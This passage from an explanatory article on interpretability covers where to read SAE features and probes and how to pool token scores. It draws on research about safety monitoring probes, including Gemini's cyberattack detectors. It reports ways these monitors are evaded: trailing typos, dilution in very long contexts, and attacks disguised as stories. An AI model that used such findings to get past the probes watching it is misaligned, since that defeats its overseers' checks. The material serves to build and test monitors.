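where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 2$, the feature is silent wherever $c$ is below 1. If the strengths at five neighbouring tokens are 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.9, the activities are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0. The property is present in all five vectors, but a highlighted display suggests that it belongs to the fourth word. Penalising the number of active features instead of their total activity also creates a cut-off.

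When a feature about a whole passage turns on and off within it, the pattern may reflect the SAE's activation cut-off more than the passage. An SAE that also took earlier positions as input might mark such a property once, where it begins. But a more powerful SAE might do some of the model's computation, which would make its features harder to interpret.

### The same property at different tokens

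The choice of token can affect probes just as much, even though they have no sparsity penalty. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, asked four models to rate how concrete a noun is, from 1 to 5. The models' written ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58 to 0.70. Ghosh and Jiang also trained a small neural network to predict the human ratings from the vector at the prompt's last token. Its predictions correlated with those ratings at $r \approx 0.98$ when the noun was the last word in the prompt, and at about 0.80 ± 0.10 when other words followed it.

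Ghosh and Jiang suggest that models prioritise the most recent words, and they used the wording that produced the highest correlation. But a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean a worse reading, because people had rated the words in isolation, and "window" is more concrete on its own than in "a window of opportunity". In the main experiment, adding a sentence lowered the correlation from 0.98 to between 0.82 and 0.92, and the correlation declined in later layers, as expected if the model was computing the noun's meaning in context. Reading right after the noun may also make the task too easy, because the probe can identify the noun and output its usual rating. The 25,000 sentences contained 15,853 different nouns, so some nouns could have appeared in both the training and the test data.

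In an older example, from 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported that information about whether a model's answer is true is concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer. If the model writes "The landmark is in Seattle, which is on the coast", the exact answer is "Seattle", so the information would be concentrated there rather than at the last word.

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, recount this finding and offer a way to choose positions without training a probe at each one. They tested it on two reasoning models that move an agent through a maze. First they list words related to the property of interest, such as "left" and "up" for direction. Then they use the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that takes account of how a change in a middle-layer vector $h$ would, on average, affect the final layer. The "loudness" of the property is the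 log of the total probability that the lens gives to the listed words:

$$\log \sum_{v \in V} \text{softmax}\left(W_U \bar{J}_l\, h\right)_v$$

Here $V$ is the word list, $W_U$ the output matrix and $\bar{J}_l$ the average effect of layer $l$ on the final layer.

The probes predicted which way the model would move if it had to answer at that token. Their accuracy depended more on position than on layer. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, they were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate at loud positions than at random ones in every layer, whereas accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Excluding direction words and the two tokens on either side of each did not remove the advantage, so the probes weren't only detecting words like "left" in the text. These results cover one kind of task and one property, and results for a second property, the layout of the maze, were inconclusive.

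They also tested the common idea that sentence-final punctuation is a good place to probe. The table shows linear probe accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

| Probe trained at | Tested at sentence-final punctuation | Tested at random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-final punctuation | 58.0 | 41.3 |
| Random tokens | 51.8 | 50.9 |

A probe trained at punctuation did well there but poorly elsewhere, so the form of the information it learned is partly specific to punctuation. The probe trained at random tokens did about equally well in both places. A direction that works at a full stop should be checked on other kinds of token before it is used to colour every word in a document.

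Reading from a single position is also fragile. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious requests from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. They then added an average of 3.3 small typing errors to each message, such as a full stop in place of a question mark, mostly near the end. The detection rate fell to 85.4%, although the errors rarely changed what the user was asking for.

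One remedy is to read the probe slightly later. A program can copy the model's stored keys and values, add a short fixed phrase after the message, read the probe there and discard the copy, so the user sees no difference. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Averaging the vectors of the last 16 tokens also worked, with a loss of 0.9 points. But when typos affected every second word, the loss with averaging was 4.5 points, because few clean tokens were left to average.

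### Combining many tokens

A monitoring system usually needs one score for a whole text. Let $s_i$ be a probe's score at token $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens. The common ways of pooling are:

- Last token: use $s_n$.
- Mean: average all the scores.
- Maximum: use the highest score.
- Rolling window: average each run of, say, 10 neighbouring tokens, and use the highest average.
- Attention-weighted: use $\sum_i a_i s_i$, where the weights $a_i$ come from a softmax over a second set of learned scores.

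For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. With a nonlinear probe, the two results can differ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, which also provides a heat map of the tokens.

The table shows a text of 200 tokens in which one token scores 8 and the rest score 0. The attention-weighted method also uses a second set of scores, assumed here to be 5 for that token and 0 for the others. The table also shows a text of 20,000 tokens with only one such token.

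| Pooling | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attention-weighted | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The last-token score would be 8 if the important token came last. These scores come from a fixed probe, and a probe trained specifically on the last token might detect some information there about an earlier important token. Attention-weighting works well on the short text, where the important token gets 43% of the weight. In the long text, the other 19,999 tokens each get a tiny weight, but together they get over 99% of the total.

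The maximum looks like the obvious choice until false alarms come in. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold by chance, independently of the others. The probability that a harmless text triggers an alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which is 2% for 200 tokens and 86% for 20,000. A rolling window guards against isolated spikes. With a threshold of 4, it ignores a single token that scores 8 but catches a phrase in which at least five tokens out of ten do. It would therefore miss the text in the example, which is the right decision only if one token is weak evidence.

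The mean is better for detecting a property that is spread thinly over a text. Suppose ordinary scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and every token in a relevant text scores 0.3 higher on average. Over 200 independent tokens, the mean varies by only about 0.07, so a rise of 0.3 is easy to detect. The maximum also rises by 0.3, but this is harder to detect because the maximum varies by about 0.4 from text to text. The maximum is better for detecting the single token that scores 8. That token raises the mean by only 0.04, which is within the mean's normal variation, but it stands out clearly in the maximum.

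Experiments broadly support this. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared pooling methods on conversations in which a model's response could cause serious harm. Attention-weighted, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best, while using only the last token did consistently poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation. Max and rolling-window pooling came close to the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words determine the stakes there.

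In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) found a similar contrast in models that turn a text into one vector for search. When a question concerned one person or organisation in a sentence of about 30 words, giving more weight to the relevant tokens raised a probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. Reweighting changed accuracy by less than a percentage point when the question concerned the country that a news article was about. Most of the articles named the country or its people, and a probe on the original vector was already 94–96% accurate.

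Other results are harder to reconcile. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for environmental topics in company-related text, but the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum was worse than the last token in all six comparisons. But that study fitted its directions at the last token and then applied them to every token, so the result may have the same cause as the poor transfer from punctuation. The study doesn't show how well the maximum would work with a probe trained on all tokens.

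### Probes on Gemini

Long texts are a practical problem for companies that use probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, and the thresholds were also set on short prompts. The probes were then tested on very long prompts, made by placing a request before, after or within large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

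| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long texts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum for each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window with attention weights | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

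(A head here is a separate scoring direction within the probe, and the probe adds up the results from all its heads.)

The mean and attention-weighted probes look reasonable on short attacks and almost useless on long ones. A request of 50 tokens that each score 8 would add only 0.0004 to the mean over 900,000 tokens. The probe with 20 heads has the opposite problem, because each head's maximum tends to rise with the length of the text. Adding 20 of these maximums together probably made this worse. For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling window, which uses attention weights within each run of 10 tokens.

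The attention-weighted probe that also trained on long texts did just as well, so the method can handle long texts if it is trained on them. But training it cost 22 times as much. The probes are still not secure against a determined attacker. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them.

A probe's weights show which positions helped the probe separate the training examples. Gemini itself may read the information from other positions.

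### A checklist for reporting a reading

1. Token: name the exact token and say how it was chosen. "The final newline of the chat template" is precise, while "the end of the prompt" could mean the user's question mark or the colon after "Assistant", where probes for harm and emotion can give different results. Report the same reading at neighbouring tokens and on unrelated prompts. For an SAE feature, include weak and silent examples as well as the strongest ones.

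2. Layer: give the layer and show the results for the others. Henry (2026), in the corrected version of *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tested seven concepts in 35 models and found that the separation between contrasting texts often peaks at several depths, so a single "best layer" can hide part of the pattern.

3. Normalisation: say whether the score is a cosine or depends on the length of the vector, and which positions were left out. A few positions can dominate. In Mistral 7B, according to *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), 5% of positions accounted for 68% of the variance between positions, compared with 14–16% in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

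4. Pooling: give the formula, the size of any window, and the lengths of the training and test texts. Report misses and false alarms separately for short and long texts, with the threshold fixed in advance.

5. Causal test: say what was changed, at which position and layer, what the model did differently, and what happened with a random or unrelated change of the same size. If there was no such test, report only that the feature was active or that the property was decodable at that token.
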